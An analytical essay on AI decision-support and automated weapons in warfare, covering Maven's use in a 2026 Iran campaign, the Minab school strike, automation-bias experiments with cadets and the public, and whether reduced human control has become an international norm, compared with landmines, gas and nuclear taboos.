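Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in an interview replayed in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) that planning about 1,000 targets for the Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, whereas one person had now done the equivalent work for twice as many in two weeks. Sankar sells the product, so he may be exaggerating. But if he is right, that person had about two and a half minutes for each target in a 40-hour week, or less than seven minutes working 16 hours every day. Others may have checked the targets afterwards. Sankar cited the figure to praise the software, but it also raises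 the question of who checked the targets.

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Washington Post report cited by Military Times. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, that the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

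Democracy Now! gives the Trump administration's figure of 11,000 targets by the 32nd day, while *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 13,000 after one month, which may include Israeli strikes. These are about 340 and 430 targets a day, so both fit the think tank's estimate.

The number of strikes doesn't establish that the officers reviewing targets were rushed. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but if 50 officers had each worked 12 hours, they would have had 36 minutes for each target. Planners had also probably prepared many of the first day's targets well before the war. The share of Maven's proposals that officers rejected would be more useful, since a rate near zero would mean that the software was almost perfect or that nobody was really checking. None of these reports gives that figure, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment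 to Newsmax on how Maven had performed.

It is reasonably well established that American forces used Maven extensively in Iran, that it brought commanders information in minutes instead of hours or days, and that the forces struck targets at a very high rate. Former officials told O'Connor that the software had largely worked as programmed, but that the people using it may have been unable to keep up. Their view fits the concern about shrinking review time, though it is an opinion rather than a measurement.

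Ukraine also uses decision-support software in its war with Russia. Kahn and colleagues name Delta, GIS Arta and Kropyva, which combine data from battlefield sensors and offer recommendations. Ukraine's defence ministry announced in 2025 that it had introduced Delta at every level of its forces. The announcement does not show how carefully Ukrainian officers examine the software's recommendations.

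### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Military Times reported at least 168 deaths, citing United Nations and Iranian officials. A United Nations mission later put the death toll at 157 and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

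The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It had once been inside the compound, but satellite images show that a wall separated the two by 2016. Sources briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that American officers had created the coordinates from outdated intelligence that did not show the school. The school had its own website, so its existence was public information.

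AI's role is uncertain. Former military officials told the news site Semafor that people were to blame because they had fed Maven old data. Bloomberg later reported, according to EconoTimes, that Maven recommended the site as a target. Both may be true. If a program recommends a building because an old record lists it as part of a base, both the people who failed to update the record and the officer who trusted the recommendation made mistakes. As of late October, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry.

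Minab shows that a person's approval offers little protection if the person relies on the same record as the software, however long they have to think. It isn't clear evidence that software reduced human control, because bad data can lead to deadly mistakes without any AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the United States blamed outdated maps and databases.

At least some American politicians did not accept human approval alone as the standard for control. More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether it had used Maven to identify the school and, if so, whether a human had verified the target. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. His statement does not establish whether anyone verified the target, because a person can make the final decision without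 doing so.

### What 9,000 adults and 236 cadets did

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how readily people follow bad advice from a machine. Their experiment involved about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each.

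In most rounds, participants then received a suggestion and could change their answer. The suggestion came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whom the researchers described as either thoroughly trained and tested or still in training. The researchers randomized whether the suggestion was right or wrong.

Participants with the least background in AI changed their answer after an AI suggestion about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI trust it too much, while those who know a lot are better at judging when to rely on it.

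This conclusion is less secure than the sample size suggests. The researchers' main measure counts good changes together with bad ones, though changing an answer is a mistake only if the suggestion is wrong. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The low rate at the top probably depends on few people, because only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly.

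When the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly trained, participants changed their answers more often in response to the human analyst than to the algorithm. They preferred the algorithm only when the adviser was still in training.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the participants in the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to work out the right answer.

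| Measure | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same error, as a share of rounds in which the AI was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

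The cadets were thus less than half as likely to make an error by following the AI, which is encouraging. Kahn and colleagues call their study the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They think West Point's training probably helped but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, and they took part three years after the public, when AI was more familiar. The adjusted estimate accounts for skill and AI background, but neither predicted who would make the error, so the cause of the difference remains unknown.

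Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as algorithm aversion, which means rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. That interpretation is doubtful because their analysis appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. The number of rounds they analyzed is about what one would get by counting every easier round with AI advice. A cadet who keeps a correct answer after the AI confirms it hasn't rejected any advice, so the 44 percent probably overstates how often cadets distrusted good advice.

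The study's more important limits concern how well it applies to war. Cadets had a picture of the aircraft and a guide to its features, so they could check the advice themselves. The researchers left out the harder rounds, in which they had hidden one of the features, because nobody could verify the answer. Those rounds are more like the situation of an officer who has to approve a target from a database record.

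The AI was also wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer whose software has been right for 200 targets in a row has more reason to stop checking than a cadet who has just seen it make an obvious mistake. And the experiment could not measure errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the software gave no alert. For example, an officer might not stop a strike next to a clinic because no warning appeared.

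The median cadet finished the survey in 12 minutes, without fatigue, fear or a commander asking for more targets. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that future officers can resist bad advice when they can check it, but very little evidence of what they would do after a month of war. Kahn and colleagues also recognise that an armed force's procedures could require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who followed such a procedure would be acting on what Bode and Huelss call a procedural norm, the organisation's own definition of how to do her job, rather than on a bias.

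### Could the software spare civilians?

Supporters of decision support can reply that commanders without it are not well informed either. A commander planning an operation has to combine a great deal of information quickly and make life-and-death decisions, as CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* points out, which is why armed forces want help. Software could show her a hospital she had overlooked or find a smaller bomb that would be enough. It could also save her staff hours of routine work, leaving more time for difficult cases. Nadibaidze and colleagues accept that greater speed and efficiency might bring humanitarian advantages, but they warn that calling the software "support" assumes that it helps. Nadibaidze (2024) examines the same doubt in *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making*.

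The *Vincennes* is a good example for the supporters, because its crew disregarded accurate data on their own screens. Kahn and colleagues overstate the case by writing that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian, which it could not do. But better use of Aegis would probably have saved the airliner.

The benefit depends on accuracy, and the known figures are unimpressive. Maven correctly identifies objects roughly 60 percent of the time, according to Defense Department data cited by Military Times. Ihor Matviyuk, director of a Ukrainian drone company, told the same outlet that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. Software this unreliable can still help an analyst who checks everything it marks, but it is much less suitable for an officer who has two minutes to decide.

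A more accurate program would not necessarily reduce civilian deaths. Suppose the new software in the invented headquarters is wrong only once in 50 proposals instead of once in ten, and the hurried officers still catch half of its errors. About 1 percent of their strikes are then mistaken, roughly the same share as before the software arrived. But they now carry out about 99 strikes a day, up from nine before the software, so they make a mistake every day instead of every ten days. The government could truthfully say that its strikes were as accurate as before, even if they killed ten times as many people by mistake.

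Whether AI decision support reduces control depends on what an armed force does with the time it saves. In the 18th Airborne Corps's comparison, Maven matched the earlier performance with about a hundredth of the staff. An army could have some of the freed staff check targets, or it could propose more targets. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that forces now use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

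*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, tests more directly the claim that AI targeting spares civilians. Shabibi examined early American use of the technology in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased after its introduction. Maven may not have caused the increase, because the Trump administration loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year the project began, and this alone could have led to more deaths. But Shabibi found no evidence that the technology had reduced civilian harm, so the Somalia case does not support the humanitarian claim.

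Armed forces could do more for civilians by using the same technology to check every proposed target for reasons not to attack, such as a school's website, a new wall in a satellite image or a record that nobody has updated for ten years. The program doing this would have to use different data from those used to propose the target, and officers would need the time and authority to act on what it found. These checks would slow the campaign down, so a headquarters that judged its staff by the number of targets they produced would have little reason to use them.

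## Are these practices norms, or only habits and military necessity?

An officer who approves an air strike after two minutes may believe that two minutes is enough, or she may believe it is far too little and approve the strike because her commander is waiting. An outsider would see the same behaviour in both cases, but only in the first has she accepted a lower standard of human control. The practice-based account is weakest where it infers acceptance from behaviour.

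It is hard to check whether a common practice is also a norm. But people who share a standard treat one another differently from people who merely do the same thing, and some of that treatment leaves evidence.

### Five signs of a norm

Five signs would help to distinguish a norm from a habit or a response to military need:

1. Many armed forces follow the practice.
2. They defend it as proper and not merely as useful.
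3. Those who depart from it have to offer an excuse.
4. Armed forces that adopt it later cite earlier users to justify themselves.
5. It persists where the military need is absent.

Widespread use is the weakest evidence that a practice is a norm, because habits can be widespread too. Most navies paint their ships grey, for example. Use matters mainly when it is limited, since three armed forces can hardly make an international norm. The best evidence that a practice is more than a habit is that people make excuses when they depart from it, since nobody owes an explanation for breaking a habit. The best evidence that it is more than a military necessity is that it continues when there is no military need for it. But habits persist too, so this proves little unless people also defend the practice or excuse departures from it.

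Citing earlier users of a weapon is evidence of a norm only if the citation is about acceptability. A defence ministry cites a precedent when it tells parliament that a gun must be acceptable because the French have it, but not when it buys the gun because it worked for the French, since that reason concerns only performance.

The emerging norm on human control complicates the question because it includes a permission. Bode (2023), in *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices*, writes that this norm "sets a minimal standard". Such a standard requires a person to be in or on the loop, but also permits armed forces to stop there, without asking whether that person can understand the attack. A navy that gives its supervisors sixty seconds instead of six does not violate the permission and needs no excuse. The permission exists if a navy can give its supervisors only six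 seconds without having to excuse it.

### Targeted killing as a precedent

Targeted killing is a good test of the signs, because governments changed their practice partly in public and others had time to respond. In a targeted killing, a state deliberately kills a particular person whom it has selected in advance and does not hold in custody.

In July 2001 Martin Indyk, the American ambassador to Israel, said that his government opposed Israel's targeted killings of Palestinians and considered them extrajudicial. According to Bode, most states publicly condemned such killings before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the states that carried them out did not admit it. In November 2002 an American drone killed an al-Qaeda suspect in Yemen, and in 2013 President Obama openly defended drone strikes as lawful self-defence.

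The United States also relied on the "unwilling or unable" formula. Under this formula, a state may use force against an armed group in another country, without that country's consent, if its government is unwilling or unable to stop the group. In 2014 and 2015 the United States, Canada, Turkey and Australia used the formula in letters to the UN Security Council to justify attacking Islamic State in Syria. Syria objected, and Mexico has since criticised the formula. Bode finds that the practices surrounding the formula are neither uniform nor widespread, and a legal custom would have to be both.

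Targeted killing has gone part of the way towards becoming a norm, judged by the five signs. Few states do it. Bode counts seven that do so regularly, though she lists eight, and she considers the United States and Israel the main ones. But governments defend it as proper, and when American forces killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, said justice had been done. Later users of the "unwilling or unable" formula repeated an argument others had already made. Excuses have become less necessary when the target is a terrorist suspect, but not when he is a state official, as the controversy over the American killing of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in 2020 showed. It is hard to judge whether the practice would persist without need, because governments that kill suspects say the threat continues.

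Bode similarly thinks that killing terrorist suspects has come to look more appropriate, mainly because it seems efficient, while the norm against assassination remains largely intact. She also doubts that the United States and Israel would accept targeted killing as a general practice. If she is right, they are claiming something closer to a privilege than a norm, since a norm would allow their rivals to do the same.

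However, targeted killing is a poor precedent for a silent norm, one that forms without public discussion. Bode calls these practices "largely deliberative", meaning that governments argued for them in public. The American position also changed within about a year and a half, after a terrible attack. Drones had been available for some time, and Bode thinks the social context after the attack removed some of the restraints on using them. So targeted killing is evidence that a practice can shift standards when powerful governments openly defend it.

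Bode also treats silence differently in her two cases. Many governments have said nothing about targeted killing, and she concludes that this "simply adds to a situation of uncertainty". Governments have also said little about how air defence crews work, but there she describes a norm emerging through "a largely silent process". She has one good reason for the difference, since some delegations in Geneva have praised existing weapons as a model of human control. But silence from the other governments should still count as uncertainty.

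### Ordinary weapons and proper ones

People can get used to a weapon very quickly. *Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use* (Tracy, 2026) traces how officials and analysts, mostly in NATO countries, talked about four Russian weapons before and after Russia first used them in Ukraine. Many had expected the hypersonic Kinzhal missile to revolutionise warfare, and General Mark Milley, then America's most senior military officer, said there was no defence against such missiles. Ukrainian crews began shooting Kinzhals down with Patriot air-defence systems in May 2023, and have since reportedly succeeded in about a quarter of their attempts. One Patriot operator concluded that stopping them was "just a matter of getting on with the job".

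The Tsirkon cruise missile and the Oreshnik ballistic missile came to seem ordinary in much the same way. The UMPK, a cheap kit that adds wings and satellite guidance to old bombs, also came to seem ordinary, but its reputation rose rather than fell. Analysts first saw it as a sign of Russian desperation, but it proved so hard to stop that they began to take it as seriously as the missiles.

Tracy gives good evidence that use can make a weapon seem normal within months. But the study is about what people expected the weapons to achieve, not whether using them was right or how much control their operators had. Patriot could hit some Kinzhals, but this did not lead anyone in NATO to think it was right to fire them at Kyiv. Tracy also leaves out small drones, which carry less explosive and have different missions, although they would be the closest comparison with loitering munitions.

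Poison gas shows that a weapon can become ordinary without being considered proper. Tracy recounts that soldiers in the First World War grudgingly came to accept it as one more weapon, and that American, British and French representatives at the Washington naval conference of 1922 compared it to older ways of fighting. Yet the governments at that conference signed a treaty against gas, though it never took effect, and in 1925 the Geneva Protocol banned the use of gas in war.

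### The signs applied to three kinds of system

The table applies the five signs to the claim that armed forces accept a reduced human role.

| Sign | Air defence | Loitering munitions | Decision support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many armed forces do it | 89 states own such systems, but how many use automatic modes is unknown | At least 15 armed forces own them, but nobody has confirmed an attack without human approval | Three well-reported cases |
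| They defend it as proper | Partly: some delegates in Geneva cite it as a model of human control | Rarely: makers say a person approves each strike, though a Ukrainian minister has defended removing that person in future | Partly: officials answer criticism by saying that a human decides |
| Departures need excuses | Mixed: American forces punished an officer and also tightened the authority to fire | Yes, but the excuses are for too little control: STM denied that its drone could attack without an operator | Yes, but again for too little: Israel's military denied that its officers' checks were cursory |
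| Later adopters cite earlier ones | Some delegates treat existing systems as a precedent | No clear example | No clear example |
| It persists without the need | Patriot crews used automatic mode in 2003 in airspace full of friendly aircraft, but the Air Force then restricted them | Not testable while jamming continues | Unknown: the test would be hurried approval of strikes that could wait |

The best-supported entries concern the requirement that a person be in or on the loop. When journalists or politicians suspected that a machine had chosen the target, manufacturers and armed forces insisted that a human decides. They would have had less reason to deny the suspicion if they did not recognise such a norm.

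The permission to stop there has much less support, mainly from Patriot before 2003 and from the American officials who, in Hawley's account, were satisfied with "a warm body" at the console. Answering a critic by pointing to the human in the loop shows only what the speaker hoped would satisfy the critic, not that the speaker considers a human's presence sufficient. This answer often failed to satisfy critics. After the strike on the school in Minab, members of Congress asked whether a human had verified the target, which is a stricter test than whether a human had approved it.

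Official policy does not settle the question either. *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems* collects the relevant wording. The American directive refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment", Britain's defence ministry refers to an "appropriate form of human involvement", and a blueprint from the international summits on responsible military AI calls for "appropriate levels of human control". All three concern what is appropriate, so these governments do not regard human control as a purely technical matter, but none specifies how much control is appropriate. Bode told Ruigrok that many states have become very invested in spelling out criteria for human control. That is hard to reconcile with the view that they have all quietly settled on a low standard.

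### Could military need explain everything?

A critic of the practice-based account can argue that armed forces automate out of necessity and need not have changed their views about what is right. Missiles arrive too fast for people to check them, jamming cuts the link between operators and their munitions, and an armed force that insists on more human control than its rivals expects to lose. Similarly, when the front row at a football match stands up to see better, everyone behind has to stand too, although most people would rather sit and nobody thinks standing is the proper way to watch.

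Bode comes close to this view when she writes that, by the internal logic of warfare, parties with loitering munitions that could attack without approval may "eventually come to use" that ability. Her prediction depends on competition between enemies and does not require a norm.

Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, goes further and argues that removing the person can be right. Some weapons, such as ships' defences against fast missiles, may work better without a human operator, and it is then hard to justify keeping one for safety. Davidovic also sees no significant moral difference between an operator picking one target and defining a type of target within an area, as long as the information is equally good. An armed force that adopted this reasoning would be defending reduced control as proper. But Davidovic is a philosopher, and her essay is not evidence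 that armed forces think this way.

Defenders of the practice-based account can reply that military need leaves room for choice. The Aegis system has four levels of autonomy, and Davidovic describes how a ship's captain can set different levels for different threats and places. A captain can therefore automate the response to missiles and keep a person in charge of identifying aircraft. If ships left Aegis at its most automatic setting in quiet waters full of airliners, the need to react quickly would not explain that choice. Researchers could check for this in the ships' logs, but navies do not publish them.

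Testing may also create a standard that the need for speed does not explain. Davidovic imagines software that correctly identifies a military target, but testers hesitate because something nearby looks like a school bus. The developers remove the misleading detail from the display, and the testers then agree with the software more often. In this case the testers were wrong, and the change was an improvement. But if developers treat every disagreement as a fault in the display, a good operator will come to mean one who agrees with the software, even when there is plenty of time to decide. That would be a procedural norm in Bode and Huelss's sense. This is a thought experiment, however, and Davidovic does not name a weapon that developers adjusted in this way.

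The reply fails for close-in guns and for munitions under heavy jamming, where military need is enough to explain why armed forces automate. It succeeds in part for Patriot, because the Army used a mode designed for fast missiles where friendly aircraft were also flying. More generally, military need explains why armed forces adopt a practice, but not what they come to think of it afterwards. A practice that begins as a necessity can become a norm. For example, hospitals have often made junior doctors work through the night because they were short of staff, and some senior doctors came to defend this as good training. But anyone who claims that a military practice has become a norm needs evidence of that later change, and cannot infer it from many states having bought the same kind of gun.

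### Can secret practices create a shared standard?

A norm has to be shared, and people cannot share what they do not know about. If the Russian and American navies both secretly give their supervisors a few seconds to intervene, they may have independently reached the same answer to the same problem.

Huelss and Bode think that hidden practices can also create norms. They point out that armed forces often use a weapon for many years before the public discusses it. Armies laid anti-personnel mines widely from the Second World War, but public debate about them began only in the 1970s and led to a ban in 1997. They mention a similar delay for submarines, chemical weapons and cluster munitions.

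The delay in these examples shows that a practice can spread without public debate, but not that soldiers came to share a view of it. Landmines were not secret. Armies knew that other armies used them, and so did the farmers who were injured by them. When the debate came, decades of routine use did not stop many countries from joining the ban.

A better reply is that allies often know what is kept secret from the public, because they learn from one another in joint exercises and share written procedures. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof 2018) describes an alliance publication that sets out common principles and steps for targeting, part of which is public. For example, a Dutch officer can learn what an American colleague considers a proper check without either of them publishing anything.

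This answers the secrecy objection for allies, but not for rivals, who don't train together or inspect each other's consoles. Arms exports could provide a weaker link, since a buyer usually receives training with the weapon and may adopt the seller's view of the operator's role. But nobody has shown that Russian, Chinese and American crews share a standard rather than separately holding similar ones. Practice may therefore have created a norm within an alliance, but claiming a worldwide norm would require some evidence that rivals know of each other's standard and recognise it.

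### Was human control ever high?

Armed forces can be said to accept *reduced* control only if they had more of it at some earlier time. Some older weapons gave their users much less control than the operator of a Harop has when watching a truck on video. A landmine explodes under whoever steps on it, perhaps years after the soldier who laid it has died. German submarines in the Second World War fired torpedoes that steered towards the sound of propellers, and their crews had to dive and keep quiet so that the torpedo would not turn on them. In 1941 a British inquiry found that only about one in three bomber crews who believed they had attacked their target had come within five miles of it.

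In a 2021 article for E-International Relations, Bode and Huelss anticipate part of this. They agree that armed forces have always tried to put distance between their soldiers and the enemy, but write that their argument is less about the novelty of autonomy than about "how practices of warfare that compromise human control become accepted". Bode adds that distance did not necessarily take away people's immediate control. A bomber crew in 1941 still decided what to aim at, even though it missed by miles. Bode thinks the important change came later, when machines took over parts of the decision as well as the physical work.

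This distinction between aiming and deciding is useful, but it does not cover older weapons that decide crudely, such as mines and homing torpedoes. Bode suggests that the debates on landmines and cluster munitions were also about a lack of human control. If so, control was already very low in some areas of warfare before the 1960s, and it did not generally decline from a high level.

The reply succeeds for weapons that leave people with less control than they had over what the weapon replaced. This is true of air defence, because wartime gunners followed their targets by hand and today's supervisors mostly watch. It may also be true of targeting software, which does work once done by analysts who assembled a case for each target, because the person who approves a target may now know less about it. It is probably not true of loitering munitions with a working video link where they replace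 mortars. The claim of a decline therefore holds only for some weapons. A norm of minimal control could exist even without a decline, but it would then be much older than computers, and automated air defence would not have created it.

### Who controls a bomb?

Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch legal scholar, thinks people in this debate look for control in the wrong place. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, she describes a routine mission. An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Before take-off he receives a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm and a recommended weapon. He flies to the area, the computer suggests when to release the bombs, and he presses a switch. Satellite signals guide the bombs to the coordinates.

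The pilot never sees the compound he attacks, and he relies on his superiors and instruments for intelligence and legal analysis. By the standards that campaigners apply to autonomous weapons, he may not exercise meaningful control. But the attack is still under human control, because intelligence staff have studied the compound, legal advisers have assessed it and a commander has approved the attack. Ekelhof calls this "distributed control" and concludes that one should ask whether the military organisation controls its important decisions.

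Ekelhof develops the argument in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* by following NATO's targeting process through its six phases. The process starts with the commander's objectives, then moves to developing and approving targets, and only then to choosing a weapon, so staff may select a target before anyone has considered how to attack it. Ekelhof estimates that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 percent of the targeting work. She writes that new technology could lead to a loss of control in this process, but could also increase control by giving staff a better understanding of the situation.

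This is a serious problem for anyone who measures human control by the seconds an operator has. Counting only the six seconds at a close-in gun leaves out the officers who decided where the ship would sail, which mode the crew would use and which zones the gun could fire into. Supporters of meaningful human control have made a similar point. One of them, who briefed delegates in Geneva on the idea in 2016, writes for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law that the concept covers the structures people create to manage war as well as single engagements.

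Bode has moved in the same direction and now disagrees little with Ekelhof about where to look for control. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* accepts that agency is distributed, but argues that this distribution raises operational, ethical and legal problems. Conn and Bode (2025), in *Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle*, criticise the debate for concentrating on the moment of use and neglecting human decisions from design onwards. Bode's policy note also asks armed forces to specify what each group of people is meant to do, for example to correct the system's errors, to act as a fail-safe or to slow a decision down.

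Whether the earlier stages make up for a weak last one depends on whether anyone, at any stage, has examined the particular target. In Ekelhof's example, several people had. When a Phalanx gun or a Harpy attacks by itself, nobody has examined the target, although the crew has limited where the weapon may strike and what kinds of target it may attack. Decision-support software poses a deeper problem because it works in the planning phases where Ekelhof locates most human control. If an analyst spends 20 seconds on a name that a program proposed, and a pilot then bombs the coordinates, each may assume that the other checked the target carefully.

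Ekelhof's objection therefore succeeds against equating human control with the operator's last seconds, and it makes many reaction-time figures less alarming, but it does not show that control has stayed the same. The reply to Ekelhof is strongest for targeting software, which affects the whole chain. It is weaker for air defence, where an armed force can plausibly say that it made its main decisions before the missile appeared.

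### The evidence that is missing

Besides the air defence catalogue and the study of disasters, Bode relies on her observation of the Geneva talks from 2017 to 2021 and on interviews with experts. But diplomats can explain their governments' positions without having operated a gun console, and more catalogues would not show what crews think of the time they have.

Ekelhof has shown that a researcher can get closer to military practice. She took part in targeting courses and wargames, observed exercises, and spoke with more than fifty practitioners from several countries, including legal advisers and intelligence officers. The Dutch defence and foreign ministries had commissioned her research, which probably helped her gain access. But a researcher who depends on an armed force's goodwill may hear mostly what it is comfortable sharing, and can publish only what it releases.

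States that have joined the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review whether a new weapon would be lawful. These reviews are some of the most useful documents, but few of the states publish them. If a reviewer approved an attack drone because its operator has as much control as the supervisor of an existing air defence gun, that would be a clear case of a later adopter citing an earlier one. If reviewers instead considered afresh how much control the new weapon needs, that would count against the account.

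Researchers could also ask crews whether they consider six seconds enough or merely put up with it because the missile will not wait.

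## How do campaigners and diplomats create weapons norms on purpose?

In the entrepreneurship account, norms arise when committed actors promote a standard and states adopt it. Governments banned anti-personnel mines, for example, because people set out to persuade them, and those people left behind speeches, treaty drafts and voting records that anyone can check. Such evidence is much easier to find than evidence of what gun crews think of having six seconds to stop a weapon from firing. That is an advantage, but it may also lead scholars to overlook standards that nobody promoted.

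### From persuasion to habit

The best-known version of the account is in Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), which divides the life of a successful norm into three stages.

| Stage | Who acts | Their main motive | How the norm spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Norm entrepreneurs and the organisations they work through | Empathy, altruism or belief in the idea | Persuasion |
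| Cascade | Governments, international organisations and campaign networks | Legitimacy, reputation and esteem | Governments imitate and press one another |
| Internalisation | Lawyers, officials and professions | Conformity | Habit and institutional rules |

Norm entrepreneurs are people who try to convince others that an accepted practice is wrong, or that an unusual one should be normal. One of Finnemore and Sikkink's examples is Henry Dunant, a Swiss businessman who saw thousands of wounded soldiers left without help after the battle of Solferino in 1859. He and the other founders of the Red Cross had to persuade military commanders to treat doctors and the wounded as neutral rather than as part of the enemy's army.

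During the cascade, campaigners no longer have to convince every government that the idea is right, because some join when their neighbours have and they don't want to look backward. Campaigners can encourage this by publishing lists of supporters, criticising holdouts and helping officials draft a treaty. In the last stage, campaigners have less to do because lawyers put the norm into manuals and instructors teach it to recruits who never heard the original argument.

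Internalisation looks a lot like the process Bode and Huelss describe, except that here habit preserves a norm that somebody once argued for.

A norm reaches a tipping point between emergence and cascade, when a critical mass of states has adopted it. Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that this rarely happens before a third of all states, or about 65 of the UN's 193 members, have adopted the norm. They base the estimate on a few past cases and do not claim it is a law. It also matters which states adopt the norm. They call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose unless that state adopts it. A country that has never made or used a weapon gives up nothing by renouncing it, so its signature counts towards the third but changes little on the battlefield.

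### How campaigners got mines banned

Six organisations, including Human Rights Watch and Handicap International, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992, when most armies regarded mines as ordinary equipment. Campaigners collected evidence from surgeons and mine clearers about farmers and children who had stepped on mines years after a war ended.

The political scientist Richard Price describes in *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998) how campaigners against landmines attached their demand to a rule that governments already accepted. An army must distinguish soldiers from civilians, and a mine cannot do so. The campaigners also shifted the burden of proof to armed forces, which had to explain why they needed mines. In 1996 the ICRC published a study by a retired British brigadier who found little evidence that mines had decided battles. Fifteen retired American officers,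 among them the commander of the 1991 Gulf War, told President Clinton in an open letter that a ban would be militarily responsible. In Bode and Huelss's terms, the campaign won on a fundamental norm by persuading people that mines were inhumane, and on a procedural norm by persuading them that mines were not very useful.

The campaign first sought a ban through the CCW. In May 1996 the CCW's parties tightened its rules on mines but did not ban the weapons. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a ban, which they would negotiate outside the CCW. At the final negotiations in Oslo, delegates could decide by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for Korea but did not get one. Under a consensus rule, it could have blocked any treaty that lacked the exception.

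Finnemore and Sikkink count about 60 states supporting the mine ban by May 1997, close to a third of all states at the time. Britain and France, both of which had produced mines, came out in favour around mid-year, and 122 governments signed in December. This fits the norm life cycle very well, which is unsurprising because the article appeared the following year and uses the ban as one of its illustrations.

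Anti-personnel mines were banned despite decades of routine use, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined the treaty. American forces hardly used these mines for about three decades after the Gulf War, which suggests that the norm influenced at least one state outside the treaty. Russia has laid them in great numbers in Ukraine. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced that they would leave the treaty because they feared a Russian attack. Roughly 12 to 20 years of membership did not stop them from deciding to leave when they thought they needed the weapon.

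### Gas, the atom bomb and the habit of not using them

Poison gas and nuclear weapons fit the life cycle less well, because advocacy and military practice both contributed to the norms against them. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), Price traces the rejection of gas to a conference at The Hague in 1899, where governments promised not to use shells whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. Hardly anyone had such shells, so governments gave up little by promising. Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres in 1915, and its defenders could argue that the promise covered only shells.

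According to Price, some of the people who did most to give gas its terrible reputation after the First World War were its supporters. To win tariffs and funding, American chemical manufacturers and the army's gas service exaggerated how powerful it was. Their warnings about whole cities choking made gas seem unlike any other weapon, which helped those who wanted to outlaw it. The lobbyists did not intend this effect, so the case does not fully fit either account.

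In the Second World War the main belligerents in Europe held large stocks of gas but did not use them on the battlefield. They feared retaliation, and Jeffrey Legro argues in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) that military culture mattered more than the treaty. Officers thought gas was a nuisance that did not fit the way they planned to fight. Whatever the reasons, people could later point out that even that war had been fought without gas. But Italy used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, and Price notes that the taboo better protected people whom the users considered civilised. Still, when Iraq used gas in the 1980s, it broke what looked like a tradition.

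Nina Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), finds a similar mixture. In the early 1950s President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained about the taboo on nuclear weapons and deliberately tried to make Americans see small ones as ordinary weapons, but they failed. Protests grew after fallout from an American test in 1954 sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and in 1961 a majority in the UN General Assembly declared that using nuclear weapons would violate the UN Charter. Meanwhile American presidents fought wars in Korea and Vietnam without using them, and each decision not to use them made the next use harder to justify. By the 1991 Gulf War senior officials hardly considered using them.

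Other scholars think the word "taboo" is too strong. T. V. Paul prefers "tradition" in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), because he thinks leaders have held back largely out of concern for their reputation and the precedent they would set. Motives are hard to infer from conduct alone, as with the officer who approves a strike after two minutes, but Tannenwald has better evidence than most because she could read records in which officials discussed whether using the bomb would be wrong.

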